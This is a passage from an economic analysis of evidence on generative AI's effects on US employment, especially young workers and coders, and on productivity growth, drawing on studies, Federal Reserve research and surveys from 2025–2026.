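ADP's customers in the sample are larger than the average firm, and their workers are in more exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau household survey, to check whether the pattern holds nationally. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth by 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data. In the national survey, the gap was only 2.2 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

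In professional, information and financial services, the gap is 23 points in the ADP data and 21 points in the survey. The two sources differ mainly in education, health care and public administration. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey for immigration may account for a little of the difference. The authors warn against applying the size of their result to the whole economy. The decline for young office workers looks real, but 19 percent is probably too high as a national figure.

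### Programmers

Crane and Soto study coding, one of the narrow occupations that AI is most likely to affect. Computer and mathematical workers make up 3.4 percent of the workforce, but more than a third of the early Claude conversations in the Anthropic index were about their tasks, nearly all of them programming. The authors define coders as workers in occupations where O*NET rates programming as important, about 3.7 percent of employment, and track them in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate.

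Coder employment grew by about 4.9 percent a year before ChatGPT and about 1 percent a year afterward. Part of the slowdown could have come from trouble in the industries that employ coders, so Crane and Soto calculate how fast coder employment would have grown if every industry had kept its mix of occupations:

Expected growth = sum of (share of coders in each industry × that industry's growth)

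For example, if 60 percent of coders work in an industry growing 5 percent and 40 percent in one growing 1 percent, expected growth in coder employment is 3.4 percent. If it actually grows 1 percent, the 2.4-point shortfall is specific to coders. The authors exclude coders when measuring each industry's growth so that coders don't affect the benchmark.

After this adjustment, growth since ChatGPT's release is still about 3 percentage points a year lower. Coders had already been falling behind their industries by about 1 point a year, and that gap has since widened to about 4 points. As a check, Crane and Soto ran the same test on the occupations least exposed to AI and found no clear change in most versions.

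Over three years, the slowdown adds up to roughly 500,000 fewer coding jobs than would otherwise have existed. The authors don't claim that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs, because many would-be coders found other work and some may now write code under another job title. They also note that a firm may stop hiring because it expects AI to save labor later, so the slowdown doesn't prove that AI has already made coders more productive.

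The result is less secure than the steady figure of 3 points suggests. When Crane and Soto make their definition of coders about a quarter narrower or wider, about half of the estimates lose statistical significance. A test that searches for the date of the change puts it in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, but on a chart the gap opens mainly from mid-2024. They think the test is picking up the end of the pandemic rather than the arrival of AI. That is plausible, but it also shows how hard the two are to separate.

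### Why large effects on small groups barely change the total

Take a group that makes up 2 percent of all employment, a share chosen only for illustration. If its employment is 19 percent lower than it would have been, the effect on total employment is:

0.02 × 0.19 = 0.0038, or 0.38 percent

Over three and a half years, that is about 0.1 percent a year, even if none of those people find other work. The effect would be too small to distinguish from ordinary changes in hiring.

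The real group is probably somewhat larger. In a rough calculation, Crane and Soto assume that 7.6 percent of workers are aged 22 to 25 and that two-fifths of them are in highly exposed jobs, which is about 3 percent of employment. A 19 percent shortfall in that group would be almost 0.6 percent of all jobs, again before subtracting anyone who found work elsewhere. The 500,000 missing coding jobs are about 0.3 percent of all jobs. Many coders are young, so adding the two figures would count some jobs twice.

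A Dallas Fed study, *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026), reached a similar conclusion from public data. It found that AI exposure was associated with employment declines only among younger workers, and inferred that AI has had only a slight effect on the overall unemployment rate. A small overall effect is therefore compatible with the 19 percent figure for one group.

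### What employers report

In surveys, employers report directly whether AI has changed their employment, so researchers don't have to infer the effect from exposure to AI. In the Census Bureau's supplement from the winter of 2025–26, 2.3 percent of respondents said AI had increased employment at their business over the previous six months, 2.0 percent said it had reduced it, and 95.7 percent reported no change. Tabarrok notes that the answers were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer businesses used AI.

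Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives in four countries and got similar answers, with nine in ten reporting no effect on employment over three years. On average, the executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 percent. The executives' forecast, which comes to less than a quarter of a percent a year, supports the view that more change is coming, but not that it will be dramatic.

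In September 2026, the New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reported on surveys of businesses in New York and northern New Jersey. Kaufman (2026), in *Everyone Is Wrong About AI and Jobs. The Data Just Proved It*, a newsletter article about business surveys in the same region, reports that 61 percent of service firms use AI, up from 40 percent a year earlier, with no surge in layoffs. This is useful evidence against mass dismissals, but it is less informative about young people, who are affected mainly when firms don't hire them.

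In October, the New York Fed published a second analysis, *AI Adoption and Employment Expectations* (Aarons and Sarkar, 2026), which used the Fed's 2025 survey of small business credit to examine what small businesses that use AI expect for their employment and revenue over the next 12 months. A day later, Hale (2026) reported in *Small businesses that adopt AI are more optimistic about growth* that small businesses adopting AI are more optimistic about revenue and employment. This optimism may not come from AI, because owners who already expect to grow may be more willing to buy new tools.

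Managers answering any of these surveys may not know whether their firms would have hired more people without AI. Surveys that count every firm equally, like the Census Bureau's, also don't show how many jobs changed.

### Missing white-collar jobs

The largest recent estimate of missing white-collar jobs comes from a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the report found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to firms hiring fewer people, which matches the ADP evidence, and names AI as a possible cause.

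The 1.5 million is about 1 percent of all jobs. It is the gap between actual employment and an extended trend line, so it includes every cause of weak white-collar hiring. More than half of it is projected growth that didn't happen. Using a trend from before the pandemic avoids treating the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022 as normal, but it still assumes that white-collar employment would have kept growing at its old pace for years.

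In February, the Burning Glass Institute itself offered a broader explanation for job losses since late 2022 in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services, which occurred even as output in those sectors grew. *1 big thing* (2026) attributed the losses to companies correcting pandemic-era overhiring, streamlining operations and automating work, partly with AI.

RAISE US also has a stake in the subject. Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, reports that RAISE US began with more than $500 million for education and training, and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. This is a reason to keep the job count separate from the suggestion about its cause, though it does not make the count wrong.

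### Other explanations for weak hiring

Occupations exposed to AI differ from others in many ways besides that exposure. Their workers are more likely to have college degrees, work in offices and be able to work from home, and these occupations boomed during the pandemic. Anything else that hurt them after 2022 would also produce a link between exposure and weak employment.

**Interest rates.** The Fed began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, and companies that depend on borrowed money often respond by hiring less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for how strongly each occupation has reacted to interest rates in the past, which changes the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. Their measure of past reactions mostly reflects how goods industries responded before 2020, so it may miss effects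 on office work. The gap also kept widening after rates had stabilized and begun to fall, which is more persuasive evidence that interest rates don't explain it.

Crane and Soto's industry adjustment also removes the effect of interest rates if higher rates shrink all occupations in an industry equally. But higher rates might shrink some occupations more than others. For example, a software company short of money may cancel new products and cut programmers before accountants.

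**Overhiring in 2021 and 2022.** Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then pulled back. Excluding computer occupations leaves the ADP result for young workers essentially unchanged, and excluding technology firms makes it only slightly smaller. From 2018–19 to mid-2020, exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed ones, and they have since lost about 30. A return to normal explains the first 13 points of that fall but not the other 17, which came after November 2022.

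Crane and Soto find that employment in the industries that rely on coders is about where those industries' pre-pandemic growth would predict. Overhiring can therefore explain why those industries stopped growing, but it explains less well why coders' share of their workforce has fallen.

From 2022, a US tax law required companies to spread deductions for research costs, including software developers' pay, over several years instead of taking them at once. This made developers more expensive during the period in which researchers are trying to measure AI's effect, so the two effects are hard to separate. Crane and Soto find a similar slowdown in industries that employ few coders, where the tax change should have mattered less, but they consider the question open. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025, and the gap for young workers kept growing.

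Remote work may help explain weak junior hiring if firms that learned to manage remote staff moved work abroad or became less willing to train beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find slower growth even in AI-exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and file clerk, so remote work can't fully explain the pattern. But Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job postings, found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring. The two teams have not fully resolved the disagreement.

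Crane and Soto's method can't distinguish the effects of AI from those of outsourcing. If a bank sends its programming to India, coders become a smaller share of its American staff, just as they would if AI did the work. In one of their historical examples, Crane and Soto find the same kind of decline among data entry workers from the 1990s and suggest offshoring as a possible cause.

**Immigration.** Equitable Growth lists immigration crackdowns, along with tariffs and low consumer confidence, among possible causes of a weaker job market. Neither of the two main studies directly tests for the effect of immigration, which could change the exposure gap in either direction. Many immigrants work in construction, cleaning and food service, where exposure is low, so high immigration would speed up growth in the comparison group and a crackdown would slow it.

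Evidence from abroad can help test explanations specific to the United States. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) notes that researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of exposed young workers in Britain, which an American tax law can't explain. But those declines began in 2022, which is early for ChatGPT to have caused them.

Education poses the most serious challenge to the ADP result. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths falls from about 18 to 9 points. In a second sample it falls from 19 to 6 points and is no longer statistically significant. The interpretation depends on why graduates' jobs are doing badly. If AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. If the cause is something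 else, such as lost learning during the pandemic, the unadjusted figure overstates AI's effect.

AI is probably responsible for some of the decline. Interest rates, overhiring and remote work don't readily explain why jobs were lost where AI is used to automate work but not where it is used to complement workers, or why the losses are steadily smaller among older workers. The decline is also steepest in the states that use Claude most, although this correlation could have many causes. The evidence does not show precisely how much of the decline is due to AI, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not causal estimates.

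### Pay

Most of the evidence suggests AI has affected the number of jobs more than pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in base pay between jobs more and less exposed to AI, though they lack data on bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid occupations. Crane and Soto find no break in coders' average wages.

Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, reach the opposite conclusion. They compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 for the investment firm Apollo and find no effect on employment but a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth in occupations with heavy Claude use. They interpret this as firms keeping AI's gains by holding down pay. The wage effects are largest among service workers and the lowest-paid quarter, and are not significant for top earners. This pattern would be strange if AI were the cause, because AI use is most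 common in well-paid office jobs. Low-wage workers' pay has moved differently from other workers' pay since the pandemic, which may account for some of the result.

A Census Bureau working paper from September, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), follows college majors instead of occupations. For new graduates with the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points. Their earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying sectors.

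This is consistent with stable pay within each occupation. If all graduates in a major used to start at $70,000 and a fifth of them now take jobs paying $45,000, average earnings fall by $5,000, or 7 percent, even though neither job pays less than before. A study that tracks pay by occupation would not detect this loss.

### Evidence since June 2026

Research published since Carollo and colleagues finished most of their analysis strengthens their finding on early-career workers. The gap in the ADP data has widened to 19 percent. The Census Bureau, using a different method, found both fewer jobs and lower earnings among graduates, so the damage also looks broader.

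The newer evidence does not overturn the judgment that the total effect is small. The ADP data to June 2026 show no widespread job losses, and the New York Fed's surveys report changes in work more than job losses. The Burning Glass report is the best reason to doubt that judgment. If AI caused even half of the 1.5 million shortfall, its effect would be about 0.5 percent of all jobs, somewhat larger than the shortfall among coders alone. Nobody has yet shown how much of the shortfall AI caused.

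Hiring data from the second half of 2026 will be a stricter test of whether AI is causing the gap. The pandemic boom and the rise in interest rates are now years in the past, so they explain the gap less convincingly if it keeps widening. If AI is the main cause, the gap should also begin to appear among workers in their late twenties, for whom the ADP data already show a smaller decline linked to automation.

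## Effects on productivity

Carollo and colleagues judge AI's effect on productivity, like its effect on employment, to be small so far. They note that US productivity growth has risen in recent years, but that most of the rise began before generative AI spread, so other causes probably explain most of it. Both the rise and its timing are well supported, but they are better evidence about what started the pickup than about what is sustaining it now.

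### The pickup in productivity growth

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), output per hour at private businesses outside farming grew 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019 and 2.2 percent a year from 2019 to 2025. The later rate is close to the average since 1947 of 2.1 percent (Bureau of Labor Statistics 2026), and looks high mainly because the earlier rate was so low. Growth was nearly 3 percent a year during the computer boom of 1995 to 2004, according to a paper by the economist Chad Syverson for the Economic Innovation Group (2026).

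The difference would still matter a great deal if it lasted. After ten years at 2.2 percent instead of 1.5, output per hour would be about 7 percent higher:

(1.022 ÷ 1.015)¹⁰ ≈ 1.07

Productivity growth has not risen along with AI use. It was 3.0 percent in 2024, 2.2 percent in 2025 and 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' (BLS) *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports an annual rate of 3.6 percent for the third quarter alone. Together, the yearly and quarterly rates imply that growth averaged only about 1.6 percent in the three quarters before it. Econbrowser also attributes most of the third quarter's improvement in GDP growth to inventories, goods that firms produced or imported but had not yet sold. BLS will probably raise the quarterly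 productivity figure, because the Bureau of Economic Analysis has since revised GDP growth upward, but even a full extra percentage point would add only about a quarter of a point to the yearly rate.

The Economist points out that the combination of weak hiring and solid output growth in 2025, which some commentators have also taken as a sign of AI's effects, was not unusual. Output has outgrown employment by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of the years since 1950.

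Some of the pickup may come from errors in counting hours. The Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of annual productivity growth since late 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent because it had revised hours worked down in every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 and left its output estimates unchanged. This revision accounts for more than a quarter of the pickup. The Productivity Institute warns in *Q1 2026* that the benchmark employment data exclude unauthorized immigrants who are still working. If statisticians count the houses these workers build but miss some of their hours, output per hour looks too high. Nobody has shown how large this error is.

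### What came before generative AI

Productivity jumped early in the pandemic and then fell back. Syverson thinks most of this swing was spurious, because who was working and how much of their capacity firms used changed more than firms' actual efficiency did. After the swing ended in mid-2022, output per hour settled into its faster rate of growth.

ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Almost a year later, fewer than 4 percent of businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI, and spending on AI was still small relative to the economy. Generative AI therefore can't have started the pickup in productivity growth, even if the start date is moved by a few months to late 2022.

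Syverson's main alternative explanation is the burst of job switching and business creation as the economy reopened, and the timing fits. People who change jobs often move to firms that can pay more because they produce more, and new firms take customers from less efficient ones. Both raise average productivity without any new technology.

Tighter immigration policy and a sharp fall in temporary employment could also have kept productivity growth up later, according to The Economist. Both remove workers from relatively low-productivity jobs, which raises average productivity. For example, if 90 workers each produce $50 an hour and 10 each produce $20, the average is $47. If five of the less productive workers leave, the average rises 3 percent, to about $48.40, even though no remaining worker produces more and total output falls.

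### Whether AI has since taken over

The date when growth picked up doesn't establish what is driving it today. In a hypothetical case, job switching and new businesses add 0.7 percentage point to annual growth in 2022, and AI adds nothing. By 2026, the contribution from job switching and new businesses has faded to 0.3 point, and AI adds 0.4. Growth is 2.2 percent in both years and the pickup still dates from 2022, but AI accounts for more than half of the pickup by 2026.

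Syverson accepts this possibility and thinks AI becomes a more plausible cause the longer the pickup in growth lasts. Carollo and colleagues also allow for it, since they write only that the rise "mostly" came before the current AI innovations.

A handover to AI should show up first in the sectors that use it most, so Syverson compares each sector's AI adoption in 2025 with the change in its contribution to national productivity growth between 2007–19 and 2019–25. A sector's contribution is its productivity growth multiplied by its share of all hours worked. Contributions increased more in sectors with higher adoption, but there are too few sectors to rule out chance.

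The result depends heavily on retail, where productivity accelerated sharply despite low AI use. Without retail, the correlation is more than twice as strong and much less likely to be a coincidence. Syverson calls excluding retail "living dangerously", and rightly so, because a large sector whose productivity accelerated without much AI is evidence of other causes.

Soto and colleagues group industries by AI exposure instead of adoption. Productivity is growing fastest in the most exposed group (information, finance, and professional and business services). But the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady, so the most exposed group's lead may be unrelated to AI. They would take a widening gap as early evidence of an effect, but as of July 2026, they did not see one large enough to matter nationally. The Kansas City Fed found that a few industries produced most of the gains, which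 also fits poorly with a broad AI effect.

Some forecasters interpret the data on the same industries differently. Stephen Brown of the research firm Capital Economics noted that output in information and communications technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment there fell. In a note that Ma (2026) quotes in Fortune, Brown accepted that firms were at first correcting pandemic overhiring, but argued that job cuts during a boom implied a large contribution from AI. The cuts could also mean that firms had found they needed fewer people all along, or that they had moved work abroad. AI companies' own sales also count toward the sector's output, so the boom partly reflects spending on AI rather than productivity gains among its users.

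### Capital, skills and efficiency

Labor productivity can rise because workers have more equipment, because they are more skilled, or because firms get more from the same equipment and skills. BLS separates the three with a method called growth accounting. Capital earns roughly 40 percent of business income and labor 60 percent, so, approximately:

Growth in output per hour ≈ 0.4 × growth in capital per hour + 0.6 × growth in worker skills + growth in total factor productivity

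For 2019 to 2025, capital per hour grew 2.2 percent a year and BLS's index of skills 0.5 percent:

0.4 × 2.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 1.0 ≈ 2.2 percent

BLS infers skills from workers' age, education and sex. It can't observe total factor productivity directly, so it calculates it as the growth that the other two terms don't explain. This remainder includes new technology and better management, as well as economies of scale, shifts between firms and measurement error. The table gives each part's contribution in percentage points. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

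| Period | Labor productivity growth | Capital per hour | Worker skills | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2% | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 2000–07 | 2.7% | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 2007–19 | 1.5% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 2019–25 | 2.2% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 2024 | 3.0% | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 2025 | 2.2% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

More than half of the improvement since 2019 came from total factor productivity, where most gains from using AI well should appear. But its contribution fell by almost half in 2025, while AI use was rising fast. One year of data is weak evidence, and the 2025 figures are preliminary, but a growing AI effect alone would not produce this pattern.

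In *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, a San Francisco Fed letter, Abdelrahman and Foerster (2026) are more skeptical about total factor productivity than the BLS figures alone would suggest. They use a measure that adjusts for how hard firms work their staff and machines. The economics newsletter The Overshoot explains that people can work harder in ways the data barely register, which raises output without making anyone more efficient. Labor productivity has climbed since 2022, but adjusted total factor productivity has shown no comparable gain. Abdelrahman and Foerster conclude that workers have had better tools but the economy has not yet become fundamentally more efficient.

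The two accounts differ partly because BLS makes no such adjustment and its period starts in 2019. In both, capital has contributed to the recent growth, so AI may be lifting productivity through the data centers themselves.

### How data centers can raise output per hour by themselves

Take an economy where people work 1,000 hours and produce $100,000, or $100 an hour. A data center opens. It needs only five hours of labor and adds $2,000 of value by selling computing to households. Output per hour becomes:

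102,000 ÷ 1,005 ≈ $101.50

Labor productivity has risen 1.5 percent, although nobody in the original economy works any differently. In the growth accounts, almost the whole increase appears as capital per hour, because the new output comes from expensive machines with hardly any staff. Total factor productivity barely changes.

This works only if the data center's sales add to final output, as sales to households or foreign customers do. If American firms buy the computing and it doesn't help them produce more, the fee is an added input cost that lowers their value added by $2,000, which cancels the data center's contribution. The example also makes the gain look more durable than it is, because GDP doesn't subtract wear and AI servers need replacing after a few years. During construction, a data center raises national output per hour only if building it produces more value per hour than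 the average job.

The Economist cites San Francisco Fed research in which underlying productivity gains were close to zero after excluding the effect of the investment surge. However, the official breakdown does not yet show a large contribution from servers. Information processing equipment, the category that includes them, added only 0.1 percentage point to productivity growth in 2024, compared with 0.5 point a year in the 1990s. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes most of the 2024 capital contribution to research, software and other intellectual property, which together added 0.7 point.

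BLS has not yet published this detail for 2025, and the largest purchases of AI equipment came after 2024, so data centers will probably contribute more in future releases. Carollo and colleagues also name the continuing buildout as one reason productivity growth may rise further over the next several years.

### What users and firms gain

Controlled studies leave little doubt that AI can save time on suitable tasks. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which call center staff became 14 percent more productive with an AI assistant, and another in which programmers completed tasks 56 percent faster with GitHub Copilot, a coding tool. The Economist describes research in which ChatGPT cut the time for writing tasks by nearly 40 percent, and AI raised consultants' productivity by 12 to 25 percent on realistic assignments. A broader review found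 average gains of 15 to 30 percent in real workplaces. Most of these results come from tools much less capable than those of late 2026.

Gains for whole firms are harder to find. Nine in ten senior managers in the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues saw no measurable improvement in labor productivity. In a 2025 McKinsey survey that Baily and colleagues cite, about 80 percent of firms using generative AI reported no tangible effect on their earnings.

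Bottlenecks explain part of the difference. If a software project takes ten weeks and programmers spend three of them writing code, doubling their speed saves a week and a half, or 15 percent. If the new code then waits for review, the project finishes no earlier. Soto and colleagues give this as one reason a 10 percent improvement on a task need not produce a proportional gain for the firm.

The American executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues also perceived larger productivity gains than were measured, and they expected further gains, especially in finance and high-skill services. The survey can't establish whether the perceived or the measured gains are closer to the truth. An executive who sees a report produced in ten minutes may overlook the hour someone spends correcting it. But a calculation based on sales and headcount would not capture an improvement in the report's quality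 if customers paid the same price.

The finding that gains come mainly through innovation and demand also makes it harder to infer national gains from those at individual firms. A firm that uses AI to design a product nobody could make before adds to national output. But if it uses AI to write better advertisements and takes customers from a rival, its productivity rises while the rival's falls, and the country may gain nothing.

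Baslandze and colleagues find little capital deepening (growth in capital per worker) among firms that adopt AI, most of which rent it from other companies. Industry statistics therefore count the servers as the cloud companies' capital, while a retailer or law firm that uses them records only a monthly bill. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on earnings calls, although the effects are not clear in aggregate data. Such calls are weak evidence of productivity gains, because executives want investors to believe that their AI spending is paying off.

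### From saved time to national productivity

If 40 percent of workers use AI and each saves 5 percent of their working hours, the total saving is:

0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02, or 2 percent of all hours

If AI saves workers 2 percent of their hours, labor productivity can rise by roughly 2 percent at most. The gain is that large only if workers spend all the saved time on equally valuable work, or if employers cut paid hours by the same amount. If half of the saved time goes into longer breaks, extra checking or unnecessary reports, the gain is about 1 percent.

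The 2 percent is also a one-time increase in the level of productivity. Spread over the three and a half years between ChatGPT's launch and mid-2026, it would add just under 0.6 percentage point a year to productivity growth, or about 0.3 point if workers wasted half the time they saved. For AI to keep adding to growth after that, it would have to save more time every year.

The Economist made a similar estimate with survey data. The share of all working hours that involved generative AI rose from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 5.7 percent in mid-2025, an increase of 1.6 percentage points. Applying the typical workplace gain of 15 to 30 percent to those extra hours gives:

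1.6 × 0.15 ≈ 0.25 percentage point

1.6 × 0.30 ≈ 0.5 percentage point

This is the addition to productivity growth over about a year. The accumulated gain by mid-2025, estimated the same way, is about 0.9 to 1.7 percent of output. The Economist considers its own estimate "almost certainly too generous". Some studies find that people work longer when they use AI, and others find that they produce low-quality text that somebody has to fix.

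If half of the gain disappears, AI was adding about 0.1 to 0.25 percentage point a year. As Carollo and colleagues say, that is small compared with total growth of 2.2 percent. But it would be between a sixth and a third of the 0.7-point pickup. A contribution of that size could easily fail to show up in national statistics.

More recent surveys suggest a similar pace. The share of workers using generative AI rose from 41 to 45 percent in the six months to May 2026, while hours of use per user stayed flat. Total hours of AI use therefore grew by about a tenth, perhaps from 6 to 6.6 percent of all work hours. If the gain per hour of use stayed the same, this added roughly 0.1 to 0.2 percentage point to productivity in half a year, before allowing for any waste.

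Hours of use are becoming a less reliable guide to AI's effect on productivity, though, because an agent can now work for hours after a few minutes of instruction. Counting only a 30 percent gain on those few minutes gives far too low an estimate. If many workers now use AI this way, these calculations understate its effect in late 2026. The surveys of executives show little sign of such a shift across whole firms, but most of the responses date from last winter.

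### Why the gains may be late or invisible

Measured productivity can fall before it rises, in a J-shaped curve, when firms reorganize around a new technology. Syverson, drawing on work with Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, attributes this to how accountants treat the cost of reorganizing.

If a firm's 100 employees produce $10 million a year and five of them spend a year reorganizing the business around AI, sales drop to $9.5 million and measured productivity falls 5 percent. If the five had built a new office instead, accountants would have recorded their work as $500,000 of investment, and measured productivity would not have changed. A better way of organizing work is also an asset, but most accounting systems don't record it.

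The next year, all 100 employees return to their normal work under the new system and produce $10.6 million. Measured productivity jumps by almost 12 percent, although the real improvement since the start is 6 percent. The gain also appears to come entirely from efficiency, when part of it is the return on an unrecorded investment. Official figures can therefore understate growth early in a technology's spread and overstate it later. For some earlier technologies, Syverson and coauthors found that the period of understatement could last well over a decade and that the cumulative error could reach double-digit percentages.

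The J-curve is a reason not to read too much into weak productivity figures, but it can't be evidence that AI is working, because a technology that never pays off produces the same early dip. Reorganization reduces measured productivity growth only while firms devote a rising share of their hours to it. If that share holds steady at 1 percent, the measured level of productivity stays 1 percent lower, but its growth returns to normal.

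Soto and colleagues list further measurement problems. Statisticians may credit capital with gains that belong to total factor productivity, or the reverse. In many services, statisticians infer output from revenue. If a translation agency uses AI to do twice as much work and halves its price, its revenue stays the same, and the statistics show the gain only if the price index records the full cut. When many industries use AI as an input, its contribution is spread across their products, so no single line in the accounts shows it.

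Electricity is the classic case of a technology that took decades to raise productivity growth. *The AI Moment?* (Daly 2026) traces its history from Michael Faraday and Joseph Henry's research in the 1820s to 1840s, through commercial lighting in 1879, to the strong productivity growth of 1920 to 1940. Early factories used a central steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Replacing the engine with an electric motor saved some energy, but the factory layout stayed the same. The large gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the floor to suit the work. Daly thinks banks that use AI to check loan documents are still in the earlier phase, because they have sped up steps in the process without redesigning it.

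Computers followed a similar path. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Bove (2026), in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient*, finds Solow's remark relevant again. The data available in 1995 and 1996 still showed no acceleration in productivity, but later revisions showed that it had begun before 1995. Much of the revival came from retail, where companies used computers to reorganize deliveries and stock. Abdelrahman and Foerster think today's mixed signals resemble those early years, and call this a reason for cautious optimism.

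These comparisons are useful but selective, because historians write about the technologies that succeeded. They also provide no clear timetable, because the timing depends on when AI is said to have begun. AI is four years old if counted from the release of ChatGPT, but Daly dates its origins to the 1930s to 1950s, which would put it further along than electricity was when the first commercial lights came on.

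### Why the authors expect large and lasting effects

Carollo and colleagues think AI will probably have "large and persistent productivity effects", but they are unsure when the effects will appear and how large they will be. They rely on Baily and colleagues, who ask what kind of invention generative AI is.

Light bulbs make work easier and safer after dark. Productivity grows faster while businesses install them, but the extra growth stops once every workplace has them. An invention that raises output per hour by 5 percent over ten years adds about half a percentage point to annual growth during that decade and nothing afterward.

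The electric dynamo, which turns mechanical energy into electricity, had longer-lasting effects because it was a general purpose technology. Baily and colleagues identify such technologies by their wide adoption, many follow-on innovations, and continued improvement in the core technology. Each follow-on innovation brings a temporary burst of growth, and these bursts overlap. As the core technology improves, it also becomes worth using where it was once too weak or too expensive.

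Carollo and colleagues find all three marks in AI: adoption is high and rising, the models have led to coding assistants, search tools and specialized chips, and the models themselves keep improving. The evidence for improvement is strongest, because costs are falling fast and models can complete much longer tasks than before. The evidence for widespread adoption is weaker, since most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. New products have appeared quickly, but ordinary businesses have barely begun to reorganize, which was the most important change with electricity.

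Baily and colleagues also compare AI to the compound microscope, which improved research itself and which they call an "invention of a method of invention". Such an invention can raise productivity growth for a long time because it makes research easier, leading to more discoveries in every field that uses it. They find evidence that generative AI helps researchers observe, analyze, communicate and organize their work, and conclude that it is both an invention of this kind and a general purpose technology.

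The November paper gives three examples of AI in research. The first is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which is an established tool in biology. The second is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which Carollo and colleagues describe as apparently resolved. The third is AI developers' use of coding tools to speed up their own research, which matters especially because better models can then help build the next ones.

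BLS estimates that research and development contributed about 0.6 percentage point to productivity growth in 2024, half through capital and half through its effect on total factor productivity. If AI made all research 50 percent more effective and the benefits grew in proportion, it would eventually add roughly 0.3 point a year to productivity growth. That would be a large effect from one channel, but it would come slowly, because a proof may have no commercial use for decades and a drug that begins with a predicted protein still has to go through clinical trials.

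### The case for doubt

Meeting the three criteria doesn't guarantee a boom. Baily and colleagues point out that productivity grew only modestly while machine learning, cloud computing and smartphones matured, though all had once seemed transformative. Generative AI may prove no more important than these and only keep growth on its existing trend. Daly also raises the possibility that today's AI is useful but isn't the innovation that leads businesses to reorganize. In Wells' article, one skeptic considers it "difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains" from what current models can do, while Brynjolfsson argues that the potential gains are massive.

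Forecasts reflect this disagreement. According to the bank BMO, the Congressional Budget Office assumes that generative AI will add about 0.1 percentage point a year to total factor productivity growth and raise output by 1 percent by 2036. Researchers at Anthropic estimated in November 2025 that AI could add 1.8 points a year to labor productivity growth, but lowered the estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points in early 2026. BMO notes that Anthropic has an interest in optimistic numbers, though that makes its downward revision more credible.

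The time-saving method shows roughly what each forecast requires. If the share of working hours that involve AI keeps rising by 1.6 percentage points a year, it will be 16 points higher after a decade. If AI brings a gain of 15 to 30 percent in each of those additional hours and half of that gain is wasted, output would be about 1.2 to 2.4 percent higher. The budget office's forecast therefore looks somewhat low even if AI improves no further.

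Anthropic's lower estimate implies a productivity gain of at least 10 percent over ten years. If AI raises productivity by 30 percent in each hour it is used, people would have to use it in another third of all working hours to reach that gain without wasting any of the benefit, or in another two-thirds if they wasted half. Present trends in use fall far short of that. Such a gain would require AI to spread much faster, to speed up research substantially, or to do far more in each hour of a person's attention than the chatbots in the workplace studies did.

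## How the paper was received, and the Federal Reserve's debate about AI

Carollo and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity a great deal but find little effect so far. This gap matters to the Federal Reserve because it has to set interest rates before anyone knows how large the gains will be. Its officials have argued about AI throughout 2026, but the paper has attracted little attention.

### Responses to the paper

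The paper has drawn few public responses. The two clearest are a short commentary by Pethokoukis and a report by the Chinese news service Zhitong Finance, which 金融界 republished. Neither disputes the findings.

Pethokoukis wrote on November 16, 2026, that the conclusion about productivity was no surprise. Pethokoukis expects AI to contribute eventually and thinks businesses will then be eager to announce that their investments are paying off. Such announcements would be weak evidence of real gains. Pethokoukis also words the finding a little more strongly than the authors do, saying that AI may have played no role in the recent pickup, while they call its effects small.

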